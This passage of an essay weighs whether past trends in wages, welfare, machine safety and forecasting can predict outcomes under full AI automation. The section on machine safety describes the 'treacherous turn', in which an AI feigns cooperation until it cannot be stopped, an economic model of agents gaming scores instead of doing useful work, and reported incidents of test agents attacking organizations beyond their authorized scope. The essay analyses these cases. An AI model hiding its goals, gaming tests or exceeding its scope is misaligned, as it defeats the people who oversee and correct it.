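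People with severe disabilities from birth are a harder case for the theory. Many never work, and they are too few to decide elections, but every rich democracy gives them some support. Compassion and family ties must therefore explain part of the sharing. Support would also be much easier to afford in a far larger economy. If output grew tenfold, paying everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of it, and rich countries already spend a larger share than that on social programmes. This is probably the best reason for optimism about living standards, because it requires only that people with power don't become much less generous than they are now.

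The history of child labour is less useful. Children could stop working because their parents loved them and were earning more. Governments paid for schools partly because the pupils would become workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Full automation would remove both the parents' wages and the government's economic reason to educate anyone. The example does show that families gladly give up work they no longer need, which few people doubt.

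Barnett and colleagues expect sharing to continue partly because they think the rich have less political power than people assume. They cite research finding that campaign spending has little effect on voters, and they argue that the rich would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago if they could. But those taxes have existed only in economies that depended on workers, so their survival can't show what the rich would do if strikes no longer hurt them.

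Boston Review's *The Deep Structure of Democratic Crisis* describes how trade unions helped hold together a pro-democracy coalition in the industrial era and how that coalition has since fragmented. Yet social spending kept rising, according to Barnett and colleagues. Workers lost some of their ability to organize but kept their welfare states, which is some evidence against the idea that benefits disappear as soon as power shifts. But employers still needed those workers, even if the workers bargained less effectively.

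### Governments that live on oil

The closest thing to a real test comes from countries whose governments get much of their money from oil or minerals. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely more on rents (income from owning a resource) than on taxes from their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government and large company in this position. They write that powerful organizations look after people because people bring in money or can affect who holds power. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies gains nothing financially by building a school, even if parents would still prefer a human teacher.

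Rentier states have treated their people in very different ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both poor autocracies in the 1970s, and each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109 and remained above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

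In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) examine why some oil-rich rulers provide generous welfare. They studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, then compared countries around the world, using statistical methods to estimate how welfare would have developed if a country's rulers had not faced a threat. They conclude that rulers who feared being overthrown used welfare to win over the population. Although Oman's rulers didn't need to tax their people's work, they had to keep them from joining a rebellion.

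This is encouraging in one way, since it means people can get a share of the wealth without being useful workers. But they need some other way to put pressure on their rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that autocracies will continue to feel such pressure, because AI surveillance could detect a revolt early and cheap armed drones could defeat it. They add that a ruler who buys off the population can always go back to repression. How much a ruler shares may matter too. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large part of the oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it.

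Norway is the best example for people who expect democracies to share wealth. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already quite democratic did not. Barnett and colleagues' claim that few people will be left destitute likewise covers only citizens of high-income democracies. And only about 30% of Norway's government revenue comes from oil. The government still relies on workers' taxes for much of the rest, and on workers to staff its police and army, so we can't tell from Norway how a democracy would behave if it needed no workers.

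Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is a less convincing warning. The country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, and nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals are still in the ground, and decades of war would have kept many people poor whatever the government earned.

The Gulf states are better evidence that wealth is easier to share when there is a lot of it per citizen. Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the Gulf regimes with plentiful resources and few workers of their own all built generous welfare systems, while regimes with large populations varied more. Full automation might make every country resemble the Gulf in wealth per citizen. But Equatorial Guinea also has a lot of oil for its small population, and that wasn't enough to get the wealth shared.

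Qatar shows that people can prosper without doing most of the work. But the migrants who do that work get few of the benefits, because benefits depend on citizenship rather than work. Barnett and colleagues put all of humanity in the position of Qatari citizens, but the example doesn't show who would be included. Even the citizens' benefits aren't firmly guaranteed. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) surveyed Qataris about which benefits and kinds of spending they valued most, at a time when governments across the region were trying to reform their budgets.

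### Prosperity without influence

Even a population that receives generous payments could lose its say in how the economy and the state develop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system rebelling or even malfunctioning.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people influence large institutions. Some influence is deliberate, as when people vote, boycott a company or go on strike. People also have influence because institutions can't run without them. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. If a government mistreats its soldiers and clerks, they may refuse to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society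 without it.

A government can come to depend less and less on people's cooperation through steps that each look sensible. A tax office might replace its clerks with a cheaper and more accurate system, and an army might replace recruits with drones because a rival has done so. Legislators might let AI draft their laws and later need AI to explain them. Crime may fall and public services may improve while this happens.

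Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Entertainment might be almost free while food and housing are too expensive to afford. A forecaster who looked only at output, or even at average consumption in the early years, could easily miss the difference between the two outcomes.

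The state could tax the machines and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. A worker who is fired for attending a protest can look for another employer, while someone who lost a government payment for the same reason would have no other way to earn an income. Redistribution would protect living standards as long as the state was willing to keep paying, but it would also give the state more power over the people it paid.

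The argument assumes that the process continues to its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology advances without interruption while humans gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because tens of millions of people who lost their incomes might vote for restrictions, riot or stop buying what automated companies sell, while they still had enough power for this to matter. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against restrictions. They may be right, but companies have lost such fights before, and voters would find a rapid loss of jobs much harder to overlook than a slow one.

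Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that people can have power without being needed. The ability to cause destruction is also a kind of power, and technology may spread it widely. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people began going to the gym. Similarly, a society could find deliberate ways to spread power once jobs no longer did so.

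They even expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses, and full automation would remove that reason. Voters also tend to see income from inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. These are good points, but the comparison with the gym is flawed because someone unfit at forty can still start exercising, whereas a population that has lost its power may be unable to get it back. Basing democracy on people's ability to do harm would also endanger everyone and give rulers a good excuse for more surveillance.

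### Who owns the machines

Barnett and colleagues expect most families in rich countries to live comfortably on their own assets, because even a small amount of capital would become valuable. Someone with $20,000 of shares that pay 5% a year receives $1,000 annually. If the payments grew tenfold, that person would receive $10,000, an owner of $500,000 of the same shares would receive $250,000, and someone with no shares would receive nothing.

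Many people are in the last position. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% had no shares in 2022. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If income from capital replaced wages and governments did nothing, income would become at least as unequal as wealth.

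Poorer families also own capital that may gain less from full automation. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually the family home. An ordinary house near Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or chips, so its value may not rise with the rest of the economy. It would still shelter its owners and spare them rent, which matters more for their living standards than for how they rank against others, but they couldn't buy food with it.

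Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening. In the past, inequality from saving tended to correct itself because the rich had to compete for scarce workers to run their new factories. Once robots can run the factories, this correction weakens. The rich also save more of their income and often earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that small savers can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 8%, the first will grow about two and a half times as much over fifty years.

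A widening gap doesn't by itself make anyone poorer. After fifty years, the owner of the smaller fortune would be 47 times as rich as at the start. But the very rich would have more influence over politics, and they could bid up the price of anything in fixed supply.

To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because owners can invest wherever taxes are lowest. Full automation would make it easier for owners to do this, since a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce. It would also let them shift their capital faster by raising returns. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all the returns in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, that country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, this would take less than a year.

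Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks the essay moves too quickly to an extreme case. The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow without limit. For labour's share of income to approach zero while human work keeps some value, capital must grow faster than labour forever. But investors will add machines only while the return compensates them for waiting and for the value the machines lose as they age. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so they lose value faster. Capital's share could therefore rise to 60 or 70% and stop there, leaving workers with a substantial income.

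While machines still need workers, Albrecht argues, a heavy tax on capital would hurt workers by discouraging investment in the machines that make them productive. This objection is strong before full automation but weak afterwards, when machines no longer need workers. If governments tax capital early, they may lower wages, but if they wait until wages have collapsed, the owners of capital may have become powerful enough to stop them. Governments could avoid part of this problem by buying shares for citizens early, as Norway did with its oil revenue, but they would still have to raise the money.

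All these proposals assume that people will own the capital. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that AI systems could end up owning it and that human property rights might not last. A share in a robot company has value only as long as courts and police enforce the owner's claim. If those institutions stopped answering to people, large and small shareholders could lose everything.

### Countries with little capital

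For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who produced little, and imported machines and methods made those workers much more productive. A country could build a clothing industry, for example, because its workers cost less than those elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of growth to end once robots can do the same work. A country's income per person relative to other countries would then depend mainly on how much capital it started with.

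Natural resources would help some countries, but probably not enough. Payments for their use make up only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

The record of social spending offers little reassurance about workers in other countries, because governments spend that money on their own citizens. A garment worker in Bangladesh can't vote for higher taxes on a company in California. If that worker's wages disappear, neither American welfare programs nor the shares American families own will replace them.

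Foreign aid might help people in poor countries live better without wages, if rich countries became rich enough. Suppose rich countries give 0.3% of their income. If their income grew tenfold and they kept giving the same share, aid would also grow tenfold. That could greatly improve life in the poorest countries, even as those countries fell further behind. But people in the receiving countries couldn't vote in the donors' elections to protect the payments, and governments have often cut aid when money was short. Barnett and colleagues' optimism about people who own nothing is therefore much harder to justify for most of the world's population, who live outside the rich democracies.

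### Purpose and status

Work gives people more than money, so someone with a generous income might still be worse off without a job. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before. Many lost track of how they spent their days. But they were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

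In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed people in a long-running German survey. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but their satisfaction rose substantially when they officially retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any longer. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation.

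If nobody had to work, the expectation to work might fade, and life without a job might feel more like retirement than unemployment. But most retired people can look back on a career, and they have often chosen when to stop. A twenty-year-old whose work had never been needed would have neither advantage. Some people would find purpose and standing in raising children, sport, religion or friendship, as many already do. Chess players still compete for titles, although software on a phone can beat any of them. It is hard to judge how well this would work for a whole society from people who stopped working while most people around them kept working.

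## Do machines that were safe under human supervision stay safe without it?

Machines have become much less dangerous over the past two centuries, and people worked alongside them throughout. Operators noticed when something went wrong and could shut the machine down. Owners, engineers and governments could then change the design. If those people were mostly responsible for the safety record, it is a poor guide to how safe machines would be if they also did the supervising.

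Two benefits are at stake: human control and safety, which means that machines rarely injure anyone. In the past, human control produced much of the safety, so a society that lost control could later lose safety too.

### How people made boilers safer

Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared records of steamboat explosions on the western rivers of the United States with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Their figures imply the following:

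| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 80 |
| 1840 | 768 | 7 | 9 |
| 1850 | 1,624 | 16 | 10 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 2 |

Someone who counted only explosions would have seen the problem grow fourfold by 1850, although the risk per mile had fallen by almost 90%.

Much of the improvement came from small design changes. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Builders eventually fitted a separate pump that kept working while the boat was stopped. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water inside a boiler turned into explosive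 hydrogen.

Regulation helped only when it was strict. Under an 1838 law, boat owners paid inspectors five dollars a visit, but the law set no inspection standards. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect. A stricter law in 1852 required yearly pressure tests and let inspectors license engineers. Over the next eight years, explosions per mile were about 40% to 80% below the earlier trend.

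British factories took longer to make their boilers safer. Boiler explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, and deaths rose faster than the use of steam power, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Some workers put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. In 1870, independent inspectors checked fewer than a fifth of British boilers. A boilermaker told Parliament that nobody seemed to suffer much "except those who are hurt by the explosion". Deaths then fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 41 a year between 1878 and 1885, even though factories were using many more boilers. Bartrip suggests several causes, including stronger steel, private inspection, more careful managers and a law that made employers liable for injuries, but can't say how much each contributed.

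In the United States, 170 boilers exploded in 1880 and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In March 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The engineering society ASME recounts that this explosion helped persuade engineers to write a standard boiler code, published in 1915 and since adopted into law by 49 states. In 2001, boilers and other pressure vessels killed 12 Americans, according to ES Magazine's *Boiler injuries increase in 2001*. The two totals come from different organizations, and factories had replaced steam engines with electric motors, so safer boilers explain only part of the fall in deaths.

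Each of these corrections needed someone to notice the harm, find its cause, and have a reason and the power to fix it. This was fairly easy with boilers. Explosions were obvious, most of the town survived even the worst ones and could investigate, and a defective boiler worked no better during an inspection than at other times.

### When machines check machines

Some machines have long supervised others. A safety valve releases steam whether or not anyone is watching the gauge, and it doesn't get tired. Giving machines more of the supervision could therefore improve safety, provided the checker doesn't fail in the same way as the machine it checks.

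Suppose a machine overlooks one fault in 100 and a checker overlooks one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one fault in 1,000 gets past both. If the checker misses every fault that the machine misses, one in 100 still gets through. Copies of the same AI model, or models trained on similar data, may miss many of the same faults. The boiler inspectors of 1838 had a different kind of dependence, because the owners of the boats they inspected paid them.

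A supervisor also needs a reason to care about the harm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses an economic model to explore whether market prices could provide one. In the model, each company's AI agent divides its computing power between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem, that earns it a score. The agent values both the score and the company's profit, and the owner can't directly enforce this split.

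When agents neglect useful work, companies want fewer employees to work alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. Falling wages therefore limit neglect to some extent even without a supervisor. But the model also assumes that neglect raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy income across the economy without affecting the agents' scores. As that risk grows, useful work becomes less rewarding and the agents neglect it more. As a result, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of neglect.

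In the basic version of the model, this restraint works through the wages of people the machines still need, so it would presumably be weaker under full automation. It also depends on the agents placing some value on profit. Pinter finds that moving some spending from AI capacity to checking what the agents do can leave people better off, but no single company has enough reason to do this alone.

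### Why partial automation can be less safe

People can lose the ability to supervise a machine long before the machine can do without them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how this happens in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

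Taking over from the machine is the hardest part of the operator's job, because the plant is already behaving abnormally and an operator who has only been watching has had no practice. The operator also has little feel for what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency may have only a few seconds.

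Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, nobody can check those decisions as quickly as it makes them.

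She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. A good safety record in the early years of automation can therefore depend on experience that people no longer gain once the work is automated.

Suppose a car's software makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and an alert driver corrects 99 of them, so there is one crash. Better software makes only ten mistakes over the same distance, but the driver has stopped paying attention and corrects seven, so there are three crashes. If the software then improves until it makes one mistake in two million miles, the car is safer without a driver than it was with one at either earlier stage. Someone extrapolating from the first two stages would have expected the third to be worse.

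If Bainbridge's account is right, full automation could improve safety by removing a human role that nobody can perform well, though she didn't argue that it would be safer and expected people to remain substantially involved. It could also weaken human control. For example, a board of directors might keep the legal power to shut down a company's machines but not understand them well enough to know when to do so.

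### Cars with and without drivers

Road traffic offers a partial test. Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance while the driver watches the road. IIHS (2024), an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reported little evidence that these systems prevent crashes. Its clearest evidence came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for several years. The institute's president compared the technology to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

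Driverless cars have done much better. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a July 2026 study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

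Waymo's figures for a longer period, up to June 2026, cover 271 million miles without a driver. Its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The closest comparison between supervised and full automation comes from insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than newer human-driven cars with driver assistance.

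These results fit the idea that a machine can be safer alone than with an inattentive supervisor, but they don't prove it. Waymo's cars differ from an ordinary BMW in their sensors, software and routes as well as in having no driver. The July study left out motorways, and Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo was the only company with enough published mileage to include. Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on just 555,000 miles.

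Empty cars also lower the injury rate for driverless crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. But about half of the driverless cars had no passengers. Counting only those with passengers raises the driverless figure to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap.

People still supervise Waymo's fleet, which is the most important limit on what a forecaster can learn from it. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, which can investigate and demand changes. Engineers study what went wrong and can alter the software in every car. The cars show that machines can do without an operator, but not what happens without the regulators and engineers, whose work resembles what made boilers safer.

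### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a car, may behave differently when people are studying it. Suppose such a system has a goal that conflicts with what people want. While it is weak, open conflict would lead people to switch it off or retrain it, so cooperating is the best way to protect its goal. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer has this reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn".

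Good conduct by a weak AI is weak evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. A bank clerk who plans to rob the vault has good reason to be honest until someone hands over the keys, so years of honest work can't distinguish this clerk from one who would never steal. Past payments couldn't show that the fund in Yudkowsky's dialogue was sound for much the same reason. Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless vehicles and robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. That holds for accidents caused by poor judgment, but not for harm that a system causes on purpose.

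The argument applies only to a system that has lasting goals, understands its situation and can hide its intentions. It shows that a system can behave well and still be dangerous, but it is not by itself a reason to think that any particular system is dangerous.

Developers reply that AI systems will become more powerful gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. If capability grows in steps, the first systems that try to deceive people should be bad at it. Developers who test each version would catch some of these attempts and learn how to prevent more skillful ones.

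How much a record of passed tests should reassure us depends on whether deception stays detectable. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be hiding a dangerous goal, and that a trustworthy system always passes its tests. If a deceptive system has a 10% chance of being caught at each of ten stages, passing all ten reduces the probability of a hidden goal from 50% to about 26%. If the system gets better at hiding, so that the chance of catching it starts at 10% and halves after each stage, passing all ten reduces the probability only to about 45%.

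Learning from failures has a similar weakness. When developers retrain a system until some bad behaviour stops appearing, they may have removed its cause or only taught the system not to show it. Boiler makers didn't have this problem, because a boiler that stopped exploding was no longer dangerous. The reply is therefore strongest if researchers can examine a system's inner workings as well as its behaviour, or if the early failures are too obvious to mistake for success.

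### Incidents and risk ratings in 2025 and 2026

Some early failures have been obvious. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent review in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. People did notice the attack and respond. According to OpenAI's technical report, it lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were likely responsible.

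Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. These incidents show that AI agents do not reliably stay within their instructions. But none required a hidden plan, and people could still stop the agents and investigate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested two OpenAI models in a simulation with the company's protective filters switched off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September. This is evidence against assuming that more capable systems behave better. But two models in one kind of test are too few to establish a trend,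 and part of the rise may come from Astra's greater skill at finishing an attack once it has started one.

OpenAI's treatment of the next version is better evidence for the step-by-step reply. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. The treacherous turn, however, concerns a system that would pass such a test, so catching one that fails is weak evidence that developers would catch one that was good at hiding its faults.

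It is also hard to tell whether AI agents are becoming more dangerous for each hour they work, because a count of incidents doesn't show how much work the agents did. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the number of recorded incidents with self-driving cars stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant. Incident counts also leave out anything that nobody noticed.

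Developers have sometimes rated the overall danger as low, but OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. To estimate the danger of AI acting against its developers' wishes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to use in his economic model. Their central answers implied little diversion for now, but these are weak evidence about whether to trust AI models because they come from AI models themselves.

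In its pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it gave reasons for it. One was that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and another was that it lacked the ability to carry out complicated sabotage without anyone noticing. The second reason could justify a low rating for Opus 4 even if the first were wrong, but it wouldn't apply to a system that had this ability.

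## How should a forecaster weigh the record against reasons to expect a break?

Economic forecasters often have to rely on a pattern when the conditions behind it may be changing. They have learned a good deal about why such forecasts fail and how long it takes to notice. Much of this applies to extrapolating from two centuries of rising wages and living standards.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized how governments used statistical models to choose policies. The models summarized how people had behaved under earlier policies, and Lucas argued that people would behave differently under new ones.

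Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. For some time after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so it looked as if a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Suppose prices rise by 5% in a year when wages rise by only 2%. Workers become cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more. But if the government keeps inflation at 5%, workers come to expect it and ask for 5% raises, and firms lose that reason to hire. The old figures were accurate, but they came from a time when workers didn't expect the inflation.

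Estimates of how much automation raises wages come from a time when employers who wanted to produce much more had to hire people. Under full automation they could buy machines instead, so those estimates might no longer hold, even if they are based on many decades of data.

Lucas wanted economists to model the reasons behind people's decisions so they could predict how those decisions would change. The models of Korinek, Suh and Restrepo do this for employers, though nobody has been able to test their assumptions under full automation. Lucas's critique doesn't establish that any particular relation will fail. Keynesian economists, for example, doubted that it explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

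### Shifts in the average

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) reviews research, much of it by Clements and Hendry, on why economic forecasts go badly wrong. It concludes that the main cause is a "location shift", a change in the average level around which a series moves. If the averages stay the same, even a model that leaves out important variables usually forecasts about as well as it fitted the past.

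Suppose wage growth averages 2% a year, and each extra point of investment growth adds half a point to it. If that effect falls to a tenth of a point, the old model's forecasts will be too high in some years and too low in others, but right on average. If average wage growth falls to zero instead, the forecasts will be about two points too high year after year, even if the old model was the exact equation that generated the past data.

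British productivity forecasts went wrong in this way after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* shows that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its pre-2008 rate, and its successive forecasts overshot the actual figures. A method that quickly replaces the old average with one estimated from recent data would have cut the typical error by two thirds.

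Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance because their forecasts have larger random errors in ordinary times but are more accurate after a shift. But the methods work only once the shift has begun to appear in the data, so they couldn't have given any warning in 2007.

A model that omits an influence can also forecast well as long as that influence stays the same. The rule that automation raises wages may be such a model, because it omits whether people still have valuable work to do after machines take over some tasks, and so far they always have.

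### Why tests find breaks late

Economists can use a Chow test to check for a break at a suspected date. They split the series there, fit the same model to each part and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't know the date, they try every plausible one and keep the largest difference. Searching many dates makes a large difference more likely by luck, so they must set a higher threshold.

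Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, applied the second method to a model of American output from 1960 to 2011. An initial calculation gave a less than 1% chance of seeing so large a difference if nothing had changed. A simulation better suited to small samples raised this to about 11%, too high to be clear evidence of a break. Using the same methods, Hansen easily detected that growth became steadier in about 1983, when its variance fell by two thirds.

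That change was large and happened almost 30 years before the data ended. Recent changes are much harder to find, and researchers usually don't test for breaks in the first and last 15% of the data. In a 200-year record, this rules out the last 30 years, which include nearly all of modern AI. A newer test can examine the last few years by comparing the model's recent errors with its errors in earlier stretches of the same length, but it still needs some data from after the change.

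A break in wage growth can take many years to detect. Suppose annual wage growth varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The average over *n* years then has a standard error of 2/√*n* points. A forecaster who requires a change of at least two standard errors would need 16 years to detect a one-point fall in average growth, but only about one year to detect a five-point fall. A sudden collapse in wages would therefore be obvious, but a slow decline could continue for more than a decade before anyone was sure of it.

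American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, but professional forecasters barely changed their estimates of the long-run rate until 1999, according to *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010). Revised data can also reverse a conclusion about past growth. One model's estimate of the probability that the United States had been growing slowly in early 2006 was well under 10% in September 2006, over 95% by December 2008, and under 60% fifteen months later.

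Economists now face the same difficulty with AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates a 57% chance that the American economy was in a period of high productivity growth at the end of 2025 based on output per hour, but only a 21% chance based on total factor productivity. When the bank's economists ran their model on data only up to 1997, the results were similarly mixed, although the surge of the 1990s had already begun. A forecaster therefore can't infer much from the lack of a clear break in 2026, and can infer even less from it about full automation.

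### Combining the evidence

Statistical tests can't settle the question in advance, so a forecaster has to combine the record with arguments about causes. One way is to split the forecast into three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that full automation arrives within the period.
- *b* is the chance of harm if it does.
- *c* is the chance of harm if it doesn't.

The overall chance of harm is then

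*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose the period is 30 years and "harm" means that most people's living standards are lower at the end of it than today. With the illustrative values *p* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.05, the chance of harm is 0.15 + 0.025, or 17.5%.

The record is good evidence about *c*, because it consists entirely of periods in which machines still needed people. It is poor evidence about *b*, because it contains no case of full automation. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at their illustrative values:

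| Input | Range | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, arrival of full automation | 0.1 to 0.9 | 7.5% to 27.5% |
| *b*, harm if it arrives | 0.05 to 0.8 | 5% to 42.5% |
| *c*, harm if it doesn't | 0.02 to 0.1 | 16% to 20% |

With these ranges, the disagreement about *b* affects the answer most. Changing *c* by 0.1 would change the answer as much as changing *b* by 0.1, but the record leaves less room to disagree about *c*.

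How much each disagreement matters also depends on the other inputs. If *p* is only 0.1, moving *b* across its whole range changes the answer by just 7.5 points, so people who think full automation is very unlikely within 30 years have little reason to argue about its effects. If *b* equals *c*, the date of full automation does not affect the answer. Barnett and colleagues are close to this position on living standards, since they expect full automation soon and think most people will do well.

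A forecaster can split *b* further by estimating *q*, the chance that whatever spread the gains in the past would keep working under full automation. If it does, the risk of harm might stay at 0.05, and if it doesn't, the risk might be 0.55. If *q* is 0.5, then *b* = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.3. More years of ordinary automation would barely change *q*, for the reason given in the earlier Bayesian examples, but evidence about what spread the gains could change it a lot. For example, historians might show that governments set up pensions mainly out of compassion, which could survive full automation, or mainly because they needed workers and soldiers, a need that full automation could remove.

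The three kinds of benefit need separate calculations. For wages, a forecaster persuaded by the models of the last tasks might set *b* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.1, which gives a 45% chance of harm. For human control, even *c* is hard to estimate, because AI agents can act without supervision long before they can do every job.

The formula uses a single value for *b*, although a sudden arrival would probably be more dangerous than a slow one. The 0.3 could be an average of 0.45 for an arrival in the next ten years and 0.2 for a later one. A forecaster who becomes more confident of an early arrival would then need to raise *b* as well as *p*.

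### Nordhaus's tests

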